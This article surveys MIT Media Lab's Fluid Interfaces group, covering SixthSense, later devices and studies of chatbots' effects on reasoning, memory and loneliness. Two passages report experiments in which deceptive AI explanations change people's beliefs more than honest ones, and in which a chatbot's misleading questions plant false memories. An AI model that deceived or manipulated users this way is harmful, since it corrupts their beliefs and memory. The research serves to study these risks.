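# Pattie Maes's influence through the Fluid Interfaces group and its alumni

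## What is the Fluid Interfaces group, and what did SixthSense do?

The Fluid Interfaces group is part of the MIT Media Lab, where engineers, designers and scientists build experimental technology. Pattie Maes, a Belgian computer scientist, founded and directs the group. Its members make and test devices and software meant to extend people's abilities, mostly mental ones such as memory, attention, learning and reasoning. The group has drawn wide public attention twice, first in 2009 with SixthSense, a wearable camera and projector that turned walls, paper and the wearer's palm into screens, and again in the 2020s with experiments on how chatbots affect their users' thinking, loneliness and emotional dependence.

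### Maes and her group

Maes, born in Brussels in 1961, earned her doctorate at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in 1987 and later joined the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Pattie Maes* page, she was a visiting professor and research scientist there and worked with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In *Pattie Maes #1*, a 2012 interview, she told Legg that Brooks was the reason she came. She said he was building robots in the opposite way to everyone else, and she liked the boldness of his approach.

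In 1991 Maes started a group at the Media Lab to work on software agents, programs that act for a user. One of them, Ringo, recommended music. A new user rated a sample of artists from 1 to 7. The program looked for other users with similar ratings and emailed suggestions based on what those people liked. This method became known as collaborative filtering, and it was a forerunner of the recommendation lists in online shops. Ringo led to Firefly, a recommendation website that opened in 1995. Microsoft bought the company behind it well before SixthSense.

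Fluid Interfaces is Maes's later group. It works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers, and its central idea is augmentation, which means using technology to strengthen a person's own abilities rather than do the task for them. For example, a device that prompts someone to recall a colleague's name augments their memory, while one that handles the introduction for them does not. Maes has long held this preference, and in *Emerging Interfaces for Human Augmentation*, an episode of the podcast Augmented, she discussed augmenting people as an alternative to building smart machines. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Her own software agents of the 1990s did things on the user's behalf. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems trained on text to produce text that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, blur it further, since the same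 chatbot can quiz a student about an essay or write the essay.

On the MIT Media Lab's *Fluid Interfaces* page, the group now says that existing devices put the world's information within reach but do little for skills that matter more in life, including attention, memory, critical thinking, sleep quality and the regulation of emotion. The group combines psychology and neuroscience with AI and HCI to work on these skills. Its emphasis has changed since 2009, when SixthSense was mainly a device for delivering information.

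The Media Lab organizes its students into groups, each led by a professor. The lab's *Group members* page for Fluid Interfaces lists Maes, a research scientist, a postdoctoral associate and a larger number of graduate students, including Valdemar Danry. Students typically build the systems and are first authors on the papers, while the professor advises, sets the general direction and often presents the work. Some students go on to lead groups themselves, as Maes's former student Pat Pataranutaporn now does. Funding comes mainly from large companies. Maes told Legg that these sponsors may use whatever the lab invents during their sponsorship without paying royalties, but that most come more for the conversation about where technology is going than for the inventions.

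### How SixthSense worked

Maes presented SixthSense at the TED conference in Long Beach, California, in February 2009. *Meet the SixthSense interaction* (Maes and Mistry, 2009) begins with the limits of the mobile phone. A shopper choosing toilet paper does not take out a phone, open a browser and look up which brand does the least environmental harm. The information exists, but looking it up is too much trouble while shopping. Maes wanted something closer to an extra sense, which would supply such facts without requiring people to change their behavior.

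*WUW* (Mistry, Maes and Chang, 2009), a short paper for CHI, a leading HCI conference, gave the technical account of SixthSense. The title is short for "Wear Ur World", another name for the device. In the prototype, a Logitech webcam and a 3M pocket projector sat on a hat, and cables connected both to a laptop in the wearer's backpack. The wearer put coloured plastic caps, such as those from whiteboard pens, on both index fingers and both thumbs. Software on the laptop tracked the four colours in the camera's video and matched their positions and movements to a stored set of gestures. Each gesture triggered a command, and the projector displayed the result on whatever surface was in front of the wearer. Without the laptop, the parts cost about $350.

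Mistry and colleagues sorted the gestures by origin. Some copied the touchscreens of the day, such as moving the hands apart to enlarge a projected map and together to shrink it. Others were postures. When the wearer made a rectangle by touching each index finger to the opposite thumb, as a director might to frame a shot, the camera took a photograph. Pressing the palms together in a namaste returned the wearer to the home screen. The software also recognized symbols drawn in the air with a finger. An "@" opened the wearer's email, and a star brought up the weather. Drawing a circle on the wrist projected a watch.

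Objects needed a different technique. The camera had to recognise a newspaper, book or coffee cup, and the projector then had to align its image with the object. The researchers printed coloured markers on the object and projected matching ones, and the software shifted the image until the two sets lined up. The system could then replace a newspaper photograph with video.

The version Maes wore at TED hung from her neck, and a mobile phone in her pocket did the computing. The pendant had a small mirror that turned the projector's beam towards the surface in front of the wearer. Mistry and colleagues replaced the hat because they expected people to find a pendant less embarrassing, and because the torso moves less than the head, which makes tracking easier.

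The shopping example from the talk shows how the parts were meant to work together. Pranav Mistry, then a doctoral student in the group, picks up a packet of paper towels in a supermarket. The camera records the packet, and the software identifies the product from its appearance or a printed marker. It checks information about the product against criteria Mistry has set, such as ecological ones. The projector then casts a green or orange light on the packet, and he can ask for more detail. In a bookshop, the same sequence puts a book's Amazon rating on its cover. Maes called another use "more controversial". When the wearer meets someone, the system projects onto that person a cloud of words taken from their blog and web pages.

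Whether this counts as augmentation is debatable. A shopper can learn something by reading why one brand of towel is better, but following a green light leaves the judgement to whoever built the database. Maes saw part of this problem, telling Legg in 2012 that she worried companies would offer such a service mainly for marketing and advertising, and that she hoped users would control what they saw and where it came from.

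The talk was also much stronger as a vision than as evidence. The TED audience saw films of the system in use. Mistry explained the next month that he had meant to demonstrate it live, but that he and Maes had feared technical trouble and the low light on stage. The objects named in the CHI paper are a newspaper, a coffee cup and a book, with printed markers to help, which falls well short of recognising any packet in a supermarket. Mistry and colleagues had not yet run a proper user study. They had two months of informal comments, all "very positive", and a plan to do more. Tracking hands by camera also takes a lot of computing and easily fails when the wearer is moving, and other researchers of the period were looking for sensors that would avoid both problems. SixthSense showed that one could build such an interface cheaply, but nobody had yet shown that people would shop better with it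 or want to wear it.

### Who built it, and who had built it before

On stage, Maes credited Mistry as the "genius" who was designing and implementing the whole system, and TED described him as spearheading the work in her lab. Mistry gave a similar account in a March 2009 interview. He said he had taken the project from concept to working software and hardware, including about 50,000 lines of code by his count, and described Maes as the adviser who helped him think about what to do next. Liyan Chang, the third author of the CHI paper, is rarely mentioned in public accounts.

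The project also grew out of things Mistry had made earlier. In his own talk at TEDIndia in Mysore in November 2009, *The thrilling potential of SixthSense technology*, Mistry (2009) described a motion sensor he had built around 2000 from the rollers of two computer mice. He then made sticky notes that sent text messages and a pen that drew in three dimensions. These devices all brought physical actions into the computer, whereas SixthSense projected digital information onto the physical world. According to the transcript on Amara, a subtitling site, he began SixthSense by cutting a hole in his bicycle helmet to hold a projector, and added the camera only when he wanted to touch what he was projecting.

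The idea of wearing a camera and projector predated SixthSense, and part of its history also took place at the Media Lab. Steve Mann came to the lab as a student in the early 1990s and, by his own account in *Phenomenal Augmented Reality* (Mann, 2015), founded MIT's wearable computing project as its first member. Augmented reality means laying digital information over a person's surroundings. In *Wearable, Tetherless, Computer-Mediated Reality*, Mann (1996) proposed a body-worn apparatus that could remove or alter what the wearer saw as well as add to it. In 1997, *Augmented Reality Through Wearable Computing*, by Starner, Mann and colleagues, described a worn camera that tracked the user's finger. Mann also dates his own gesture-based wearable computing to that year.

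The closest match to SixthSense was a camera and projector that Mann completed in 1998 and wore around his neck, shown in the encyclopedia chapter *Wearable Computing*. The full title of *Telepointer* (Mann, 2000) describes a hands-free, self-contained system that works without headwear. Mistry and colleagues were still working towards almost the same thing in 2009, when they planned their pendant. Mann was also using the name "sixth sense" for devices of this kind by 2001.

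Much of this history comes from Mann's own writing, but the publication dates are not in doubt, and he plainly used the same basic arrangement of parts first. The CHI paper does not acknowledge this. Its 22 references include nothing by Mann, though they include two papers by his fellow student Thad Starner, one of them on a gesture-reading pendant from 2000. Mistry and colleagues said that earlier wearable computing projects had inspired them, and they claimed novelty for the free-hand gestures rather than the hardware.

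The 2009 version was new mostly in its timing and assembly. Pocket projectors were now on sale, so $350 of store-bought parts was enough. People had learned to pinch and swipe on the iPhone, and Mistry applied those gestures to bare walls, using both hands. The web could now supply a rating or a flight delay for almost any object in view. The demonstration was also very easy to understand, which helps explain why TED counts 11.5 million views for the February talk and 19.5 million for Mistry's in November.

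Maes, in turn, influenced the wearable computing students. Starner has credited much of his early thinking about the possible uses of wearable interfaces to remarks she made in a 1993 class on agents.

### From promise to code

At the end of the TEDIndia talk, the host asked Mistry whether he planned to start a company. Mistry answered that he wanted anyone to be able to build a SixthSense, and that he would release the software as open source, free for others to use and change, "maybe starting next month". The Hindu reported that he had promised it in less than a month. He was more cautious in Rediff's *MIT grad Mistry to make digital 'SixthSense' open source* (2009), estimating two to three months. He said he chose open source because such things struggle to reach the market, and he did not want SixthSense to have to fit some company's policy.

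Mistry kept the promise, but it took him nearly two years, and only a patient programmer could use what he released. His project page, *integrating information with the real world*, carried a 2010 copyright line and still had "coming soon" in place of building instructions. In September 2011 he linked the page to a code repository. Electronics For You's *Sixth Sense Technology* calls the release a beta version, which seems fair. The notes with a surviving copy of the code, *SixthSense*, describe a program that ran only on Windows and had trouble on 64-bit machines. Documentation was "in progress" and an Android version was "nowhere near complete".

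MIT was meanwhile seeking a patent. The application for *Wearable gestural interface* (Mistry and Maes, 2017), which MIT owns, dates from February 2010, three months after the open-source promise. The MIT Technology Licensing Office's *WUW* page lists the patent as non-exclusively licensed, so at least one outside party has obtained rights to it and others still can.

SixthSense never got beyond the prototype. Maes told Legg this was because the lab's sponsors are very large companies, often not agile, that find it much easier to absorb a small improvement to an existing product than a radically new device. Her group kept working on the idea in other forms, including LuminAR, a projector and camera in a light bulb that would turn a kitchen counter into a screen. Mistry went to Samsung, where he led a research unit called the Think Tank Team and introduced the company's Galaxy Gear smartwatch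 in 2013.

### Later devices

Where sponsors hesitated, former students and colleagues have often started their own companies. Of the later projects, AlterEgo is closest to the original idea of a sixth sense. It detects the faint signals that speech muscles produce when people say words silently to themselves, and converts them into speech or commands. neurosociety.center's *Augmenting Brains Demonstrations*, a report on an event where Maes spoke, describes this kind of work as a way for people with paralysis to communicate and operate things in their homes. According to the MIT Media Lab's news list for the group, a Boston start-up also called AlterEgo has since unveiled a wearable built on the MIT research, though it may not be on sale yet.

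Augmental, founded by Media Lab graduate Tomás Vega and Corten Singer, has gone further and launched the MouthPad, which lets people control a computer or phone with the tongue. It has an immediate benefit for people who cannot use their hands, which may be why it reached users when SixthSense's projector for shoppers did not. An assistive device only has to be better than the poor alternatives its users already have, whereas SixthSense had to be better than a smartphone.

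Adam Haar Horowitz, a former Media Lab student, led the researchers who developed Dormio, a tool for influencing what people dream about. The poet Will Dowd used it to seed his dreams with recordings from Harvard University's poetry archive. Dormio remains a tool for researchers and artists, although Haar Horowitz now runs a company, DUST, that treats sleep as something one can design for. The group's brain-sensing glasses, AttentivU, also began as a research device, designed to help wearers keep their attention on a task. Maes has demonstrated the glasses with the research scientist Nataliya Kosmyna.

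Tulip, which Maes co-founded, is the largest business tied to her, though it has little to do with wearables. It sells manufacturers software for factory-floor workers and recently raised $120 million at a valuation of $1.3 billion. Scott Greenwald, a Fluid Interfaces alumnus, founded Three Space Lab, a much smaller firm that has raised $3 million for a virtual-reality property platform.

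## What has the group found about AI's effect on thinking?

Since before ChatGPT existed, Valdemar Danry, a doctoral student in the group, has worked on a design question that comes from augmentation: can an assistant improve people's reasoning by asking them questions instead of giving them answers? The group's experiments suggest that asking questions helps people reason better while they have the assistant, but have not yet shown that it improves their reasoning without it. The group's two best-known studies of AI and thinking, one on fake news and one on essay writing, mostly concern assistants that give answers.

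### Asking and telling

Danry began with *Wearable Reasoner* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2020), which described a wearable device that analyzed spoken claims and told the wearer whether the speaker had offered any evidence. When the device also explained its feedback, people rated claims with evidence as more reasonable than claims without it, and agreed with them more. However, the device checked only whether evidence was present, not whether it was good.

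In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry and colleagues tested Socratic questioning, in which an AI helps people reason by asking them questions instead of giving them the answer. They had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive topics were logically sound. For a statement like "My cousin got rich without college, so college is a waste of money," an ordinary AI explanation would be that one case cannot support a general rule. The questioning version would ask whether one cousin's success shows that college is a waste for everyone. People who got questions caught more of the flawed statements than people who got explanations or no help, even though the explanations were always right. Some people who got explanations said they went along with the system because it sounded knowledgeable.

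In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry and colleagues showed about 1,200 people true and false news headlines with either honest or deceptive AI feedback. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and more than a wrong label with no explanation. They were less persuasive when their logic was flawed. Explanations thus made a dishonest system more effective, although designers often assume they make AI systems more trustworthy. Maes co-wrote this preprint, but the reference list of *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) lists the version published at CHI without her name.

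AI can also mislead people by asking questions. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), including Maes, showed 200 people a video of a robbery and had a chatbot ask some of them misleading questions about it. Those people formed more than three times as many false memories as those who weren't asked such questions, and the number had not dropped a week later.

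### A month of checking the news

The 2023 experiment tested people while they had help. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks to find out what they could do after the help ended. Maes was the senior author, and the team presented the work at CHI in April 2026.

In weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether pairs of a news headline and an image were real or AI-generated. Each time, they first judged four items alone. Then they discussed those items with a chatbot, for up to nine exchanges per item, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone. The chatbot combined GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, with Google search. Its instructions were to persuade people who were wrong and reinforce people who were right. The researchers had started with 55 items and removed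 the six that the system misclassified, so trusting it nearly always led to the right answer.

The study produced three results that are easy to confuse:

| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same items, after talking to the chatbot against before | Up 21.3 percentage points on average |
| New items judged alone just after chatbot use, week 4 against week 0 | Down 15.3 percentage points |
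| Items judged alone at the start of the session, week 4 against week 0 | Down 6.8 percentage points, not statistically significant |

The press mostly reported the 15-point fall, and often wrongly. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* described it as a decline from before the study started, and Conner-Simons, in *Your brain on AI*, wrote that people had become "15% worse" than before. But both tests behind that figure came straight after a session with the chatbot. The 6.8-point fall is the fairer before-and-after comparison, and its margin of error runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. "15% worse" also confuses percentage points with percent. A fall from 75 to 60 percent accuracy is 15 points, but it means 20 percent fewer correct answers.

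The paper's title is well supported, since people who practiced with the chatbot for a month did not get better at spotting fakes. The evidence that they got worse is weaker. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or mental fatigue caused the drop after chatbot use, and they note that people seemed to recover between sessions. Almost all of the drop came from fake items, while accuracy on real ones held steady. This counts somewhat against fatigue, which should reduce accuracy on both, although bored participants might accept items as real without checking. A group that did the same task for a month without AI would have helped settle this, but the study had none.

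Eighteen of the 67 participants started out skeptical of the chatbot and came to believe it was teaching them. Rani and colleagues contrast this with the group's falling scores, but they measured the fall across the whole sample, so these 18 people's scores may not have fallen. The researchers sorted all the participants into five such types based on their written comments, but the sorting was loose. They quote the same remarks by one participant, P48, about being "fairly passive" as an example both of growing more skeptical of the AI and of growing dependent on it.

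The researchers returned to Danry's original question when they analyzed the conversations. They had an LLM label each conversation for 21 strategies, such as asking guiding questions or pointing out flaws in an image, then checked which strategies correlated with accuracy on fake items. Guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18, where 0 means no relationship) but higher accuracy afterwards (0.29). People tended to do worse afterwards when the chatbot asked how confident they were (−0.42).

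This pattern would be expected if questions slow people down but teach them something. It is only an association, though, because the researchers did not assign people to different styles. The chatbot responded to what each person wrote, so someone who already reasoned well may have drawn more questions out of it. Guiding questions correlated most strongly (0.46) with people's accuracy before the chatbot gave any help in a session. Rani and colleagues read that as a possible sign of learning from earlier sessions, but good reasoners getting better conversations would explain it equally well. The researchers also tested many strategies, and the 0.29 result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Danry told MIT News that chatbots that tell people things are more likely to foster reliance, while those that ask questions are better at getting people to learn, a reasonable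 prediction that this study did not test.

Ovalle's *Is Artificial Intelligence rewiring our minds?* (The Washington Post, 2025) describes a Wharton School study in which some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students practiced math with a ChatGPT-style tutor. They solved more practice problems, but once the tutor was gone they did worse than students who had never had one. Other students used a version that gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the answers. On their own, they did about as well as students who had practiced without AI. The hints seem to have prevented the harm without adding a lasting benefit.

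The loss can also appear quickly. In *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance*, Cramer (2026) described an experiment by researchers at four universities in which people struggled with math problems after losing access to a GPT-powered assistant.

These findings matter more if people are supposed to supervise AI. Zana Buçinca, an incoming MIT professor who studies how people work with AI, told TIME (2026) that plans for human supervision assume people have the expertise to tell whether the AI is right. That assumption gets weaker over time if using AI keeps people from gaining that expertise.

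### The essay experiment

Nataliya Kosmyna, a research scientist in the group, came to study AI's effect on thinking through her work on brain sensing. Her AttentivU glasses pick up electrical signals from the wearer's brain and eyes, estimate how attentive the wearer is, and give a sound or vibration when attention drops. In her best-known study, she used brain recordings to examine the use of ChatGPT, which, unlike the glasses, can do the user's work for them.

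In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recruited students and recent graduates from five Boston-area universities and reported on 54 of them, randomly divided into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one could use web search but no AI, and one had no tools. Each person wrote three essays in separate sessions over up to four months, with 20 minutes for each. The topics came from the SAT, the American college entrance test, and included whether true loyalty requires unconditional support. Participants wore a 32-electrode headset for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The researchers interviewed them after each essay.

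The most quoted result comes from those interviews. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting anything from the essay they had just written, compared with two people in each of the other groups. The later sessions, when participants knew the question was coming, have received much less attention. Four ChatGPT users failed to quote correctly in the second session and six in the third, compared with two in each of the other groups both times. Most ChatGPT users could remember their sentences when they had a reason to, so the first result was probably due more to how closely they paid attention to the wording than to any loss of memory.

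The results on ownership were also less clear-cut than the summary suggests. In the first session, 16 of the 18 people without tools said the essay was fully theirs, compared with nine of the 18 ChatGPT users. Three other ChatGPT users claimed no ownership. But only six people in the search group claimed full ownership, fewer than in the ChatGPT group. By the third session, 18 people without tools, 17 with search and 12 with ChatGPT claimed full ownership.

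The essays written with ChatGPT also resembled one another. Kosmyna told WBUR (2025) that they were "very homogenous", and Ovalle reported that English teachers who graded them called them "soulless".

### What the brain recordings can show

The EEG results concern connectivity, a statistical measure. For each pair of electrodes, the researchers estimated how well the recent signal at one predicted the signal at the other, separately for slow and fast brain rhythms, and weighted the result by how directly the two signals were related. A high value means that activity in one place tends to precede activity in another. It does not show that the two places are physically connected. EEG also gives only a rough idea of where signals originate, because they blur as they pass through the skull.

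On this measure, people writing without tools generally had the strongest connectivity, followed by search users and then ChatGPT users. In the alpha band, a rhythm that researchers associate with attention to one's own thoughts, Kosmyna and colleagues counted 79 significant connections for people without tools and 42 for ChatGPT users. In the theta band, which they link to working memory, the counts were 65 and 29.

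The simplest reading is that writing an essay takes more mental coordination without a chatbot's help than with it. Using a chatbot this way is cognitive offloading, or handing a mental task to a tool, which people did with notebooks and calculators long before AI. Whether it is bad depends on what they do with the effort they save. Sam Gilbert, a neuroscientist at University College London, told Ovalle that the participants may have had "more useful, more valuable things they could do with their minds." Lower connectivity is also not always a bad sign. When it fell among ChatGPT users in the third session, Kosmyna and colleagues described the drop as consistent with the brain becoming more efficient at a familiar task.

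The researchers rely mainly on a fourth session to argue that using ChatGPT has a lasting negative effect. Eighteen people returned and switched conditions, so nine former ChatGPT users wrote without tools and nine people who had written without tools used ChatGPT. Everyone chose a topic they had already written about. The former ChatGPT users had weaker brain connectivity than the no-tools group had in its later sessions, but stronger than that group had in its first. They were writing without help for the first time in the study, so lack of practice explains the gap about as well as a lingering effect of ChatGPT does.

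The quoting results from this session should be the best evidence, but Kosmyna and colleagues report them in two incompatible ways. In the results, seven of the nine people who had just switched to ChatGPT could not quote their essays. In the discussion, the people who failed were the former ChatGPT users, who were now writing without it. The first version would mean that people remember less of an essay when a chatbot helps write it, but only the second would suggest that the effect continues after they stop using the chatbot.

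Kosmyna and colleagues nevertheless based their most influential idea partly on this session. They call it cognitive debt, a condition that "defers mental effort in the short term" but later leads to weaker critical thinking, less creativity and greater vulnerability to manipulation. They cite signs, which they call preliminary, that former ChatGPT users kept returning to a narrow set of ideas. The study did not follow anyone long enough to observe the later effects. The term has spread anyway, and its meaning has shifted. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes how the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses it for a team's loss of shared understanding of its own system.

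In the most detailed critique, *Commentary on Kosmyna* (January 2026), Stanković, Hirche and colleagues praised the project and its dataset but argued that the conclusions went too far. They calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Some comparisons of essays on a single topic used two to four essays per group. The sample size matters more for the EEG results and the fourth session than for the first quoting result, where the gap was very large.

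Their objections to the EEG analysis are more serious. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests for each comparison, enough that some differences will look significant by chance. They say they corrected for this, but their critics could not tell exactly how, or how the team chose which tests to run. Stanković and colleagues also point out that a "significant connection" in the study is one that was stronger in one group than in another. Counting such connections reveals little about how active anyone's brain was overall, and in the beta band, a faster rhythm, the count was higher for ChatGPT users.

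Stanković and colleagues also question whether reciting a sentence is a good test of learning. The interviewers had asked participants to summarize their arguments, which would have been a better test, but the paper does not report the answers. If relying on a tool builds up cognitive debt, search users should also have struggled to quote, but they did as well as people with no tools.

Kosmyna and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In 2025 they said peer review had begun and could take up to two years. In September 2026, *PAUSE*, a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, still cited the study as a preprint.

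### Headlines and Maes's own view

Many headlines claimed far more than the researchers did. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* describes how coverage came to claim that ChatGPT makes people dumber. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) asked journalists not to write "brain rot", "damage" or even "brain scans". Kosmyna told WBUR that the recordings were about "how much data flow was happening", not intelligence.

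*Your Brain on ChatGPT* refers to "a likely decrease in learning skills", which the researchers had not measured. On the project's website, which has the same title as the paper, they changed this to a call to explore "any potential changes in learning skills" and told readers to treat all the conclusions as preliminary.

Kosmyna proposed, designed and ran the essay study, while Maes gave feedback on the design and an early draft. But its subject is close to what Maes has argued for decades. In a 2026 article for MIT, she told Sullivan that AI developers are so focused on building more powerful models that someone needs to consider what happens when people rely on them "day in and day out". Discussing the news study with MIT News, she said that people who "delegate" their thinking will not improve at the kind of problem they hand over. According to the MIT Media Lab's summary of her interview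 with Bloomberg Businessweek, she also warned that people may do better at first with an AI assistant but gradually become worse at thinking critically.

The first of these warnings is well supported. Participants in the news study practiced for a month with a chatbot that was almost always correct, and they did not improve. The second may well be true, but the group's evidence for it is a four-week study with no comparison group and an essay experiment whose key session had 18 people.

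## What has the group found about chatbots and emotional wellbeing?

People also talk to chatbots about their worries, and the group has studied this use. Its largest experiment, a month-long trial run with OpenAI in 2025, found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end than people who spent less. But participants chose how long to talk, so the trial does not show that the extra time caused the difference.

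Much of this research started with Pataranutaporn, who did his doctorate in the group under Maes. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, he and his colleagues argued that AI-generated characters, then better known from deepfakes, could help people learn and improve their wellbeing.

### Expectations and older selves

In an experiment published in 2023, Pataranutaporn, Maes and colleagues asked 310 people to try out a chatbot for mental health support. They first told some participants that the chatbot had caring motives, others that it had manipulative ones, and the rest that it had none. Participants then talked to either GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, or ELIZA, a type of simple rule-based program from the 1960s. People using the same program differed only in what they had been told about it.

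Of the people told that the chatbot was caring, 88 percent believed the description, compared with 79 percent of those told it had no motives and 44 percent of those told it was manipulative. People who thought it cared rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. These effects were stronger with GPT-3, probably because an LLM takes much of its tone from the user. Someone who expects a caring chatbot writes warmly, gets a warm reply and takes the reply as confirmation.

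A rating of a chatbot's empathy therefore partly reflects what the user expected, and a company that advertises a caring companion is already shaping the user's experience. The experiment randomly assigned what participants were told about the chatbot, but they still formed their own beliefs about it, and people who already like chatbots may be more likely to believe that one cares. The experiment also measured impressions after a single session, so it did not show whether anyone felt better a month later.

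Future You, Pataranutaporn's best-known system, is an attempt to put this kind of character to good use. It lets people aged 18 to 30 chat with a simulation of themselves at 60. The user first answers questions about their life, goals and personality. An LLM uses the answers to invent memories that connect the present to the imagined future, and the software ages the user's photograph. The system is meant to strengthen what psychologists call future self-continuity, the sense of connection to one's future self. People with more of it tend to make better long-term decisions.

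Pataranutaporn, Maes and colleagues, including the psychologist Hal Hershfield, tested Future You on 344 people in 2024. Some talked to a simulated future self, while others talked to an ordinary chatbot or only filled in questionnaires. After one short session, those who had used Future You reported less anxiety and a stronger connection to their future selves. The comparison groups make this better evidence than a before-and-after test, but it only covers how people felt immediately afterwards. An encouraging talk with a successful older self could easily lift someone's mood for an afternoon without changing any decision. According to MIT Media Lab's *Pat Pataranutaporn* page, people in more than 100 countries have now used the system. This suggests that it appeals to people, but doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

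### The trial with OpenAI

Future You is a brief session with a definite purpose, but most people use chatbots as general-purpose products that they can return to every day. In 2025 the group tested that kind of use directly in a trial led by Cathy Mengying Fang and Auren Liu, with Danry, Pataranutaporn and Maes among their co-authors. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reported the first results in March. A revision in October, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, changed several of the main findings.

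The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice with instructions to be more expressive. Each person was also assigned one of three conversation types. Some could talk about whatever they liked, while others received a daily prompt that was either personal, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, or non-personal, such as discussing how historical events had shaped technology. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people.

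Questionnaires measured four psychosocial effects, meaning effects on people's feelings and relationships:

| Outcome | What the questions covered | Scale | Average at week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Lacking companionship, feeling left out | 1 to 4 | 2.16 |
| Socializing with people | How many relatives and friends the person was in touch with or could turn to | 0 to 5 | 3.18 |
| Emotional dependence | Needing the chatbot and feeling distress when separated from it | 1 to 5 | 1.42 |
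| Problematic use | Use that the person could not control or that got in the way of daily life | 1 to 5 | 1.21 |

Emotional dependence and problematic use are easy to confuse. A person who uses a chatbot for ten minutes a day can still miss it badly, while another can spend whole evenings on one without feeling attached. The researchers adapted the dependence questions from a scale for relationships between people, while the concept of problematic use comes from research on behavioral addictions. The averages were 1.42 and 1.21 on scales that start at 1, so most participants reported very little of either, though a few people with serious problems would barely change such averages.

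The socializing measure has a different weakness. It mostly counts people, including the relatives and friends a participant hears from at least once a month, so someone who skipped a few dinners to talk to ChatGPT could give the same answers as before.

In the revised analysis, neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness or socializing. People who used a voice chatbot did slightly better than people who used text, but the difference could be due to chance. With more than 300 people in each mode, the trial would probably have detected anything larger than a small average effect. The conversations differed between conditions, so similarity between the nine versions can't simply explain the lack of a significant effect.

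Although the revised abstract reports no significant effects of the conditions, Fang and colleagues found that people given personal prompts scored 0.087 points lower on emotional dependence than people who could talk about anything, and 0.041 points lower on problematic use. The first gap is smaller than if everyone had lowered one answer on the nine-question dependence questionnaire by one step. Neither result is secure. Their p-values, the chances of seeing gaps at least this large if the prompts made no difference, were 0.05 and 0.04. The analysis made 16 comparisons, testing two voices against text and two sets of prompts against open conversation on four outcomes. On average, nearly one of those would fall below 0.05 by luck alone. The direction is still interesting, because many people would have guessed that daily conversations about one's private life would increase dependence.

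### What changed between March and October

The March version was more complicated, and much of the press coverage dates from then. Fang and colleagues reported that voice chatbots seemed to protect people from loneliness and dependence compared with text chatbots, but that this advantage faded among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations seemed to make people slightly lonelier but less dependent. Non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence among heavy users.

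Most of these findings weakened or disappeared in the revision. The benefit of voice is now only a trend, the effect of personal topics on loneliness has disappeared, and the lower dependence with personal topics barely remains. The finding about time is unchanged. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results on all four outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

The two versions differ partly in what their statistical models adjust for. The March model adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot per day, while the main October model adjusts only for age, gender and the person's score at the start. If an engaging voice affects people by keeping them talking longer, comparing only people with equal talking time would remove that effect. Adjusting for usage time can also make the groups less comparable, because a person who talks for twenty minutes to a flat voice may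 be quite different from one who talks that long to a charming voice. The October model is therefore the better test of whether giving people a voice chatbot changes how they feel.

Fang and colleagues also added "Extended" before "Chatbot Use" in the title and removed "Randomized", although the revised abstract still describes a randomized experiment. Both changes suit the new emphasis, since the main result now concerns extended use, which the researchers did not randomize.

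### Does the time do the harm?

Participants were randomly assigned to use voice or text, so if those groups had ended the month differently, the chatbot would probably have been the cause. But participants chose how long to use the chatbot, and those who used it longer may already have differed from the rest. A lonely person with a free evening, for example, has more reason to use a chatbot than someone with plans to see friends.

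The researchers addressed the simplest version of this problem by adjusting for how lonely people were at the start. In the March analysis, starting loneliness was a very strong predictor of final loneliness, and people who began a point lonelier tended to finish 0.877 points lonelier. But a short questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly, and people's circumstances can change within a month. Someone who went through a breakup in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and also finished the trial lonelier, without either causing the other.

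Emotional dependence and problematic use are linked to time spent with a chatbot almost by definition, since a person who feels a need for the chatbot will open it more often. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more, or were more drawn to it socially, also scored higher on both measures. This finding is also an association, though it fits with Pataranutaporn's earlier result that people's beliefs about a chatbot affect their experience of it.

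Participants averaged only 5.32 minutes a day with the chatbot, barely over the minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. A few extra minutes a day probably wouldn't make people much lonelier in a month. With so little use, the trial also can't show that talking to a chatbot for hours is harmless. Researchers would learn more by randomly assigning people to different amounts of use than by further adjusting the existing data.

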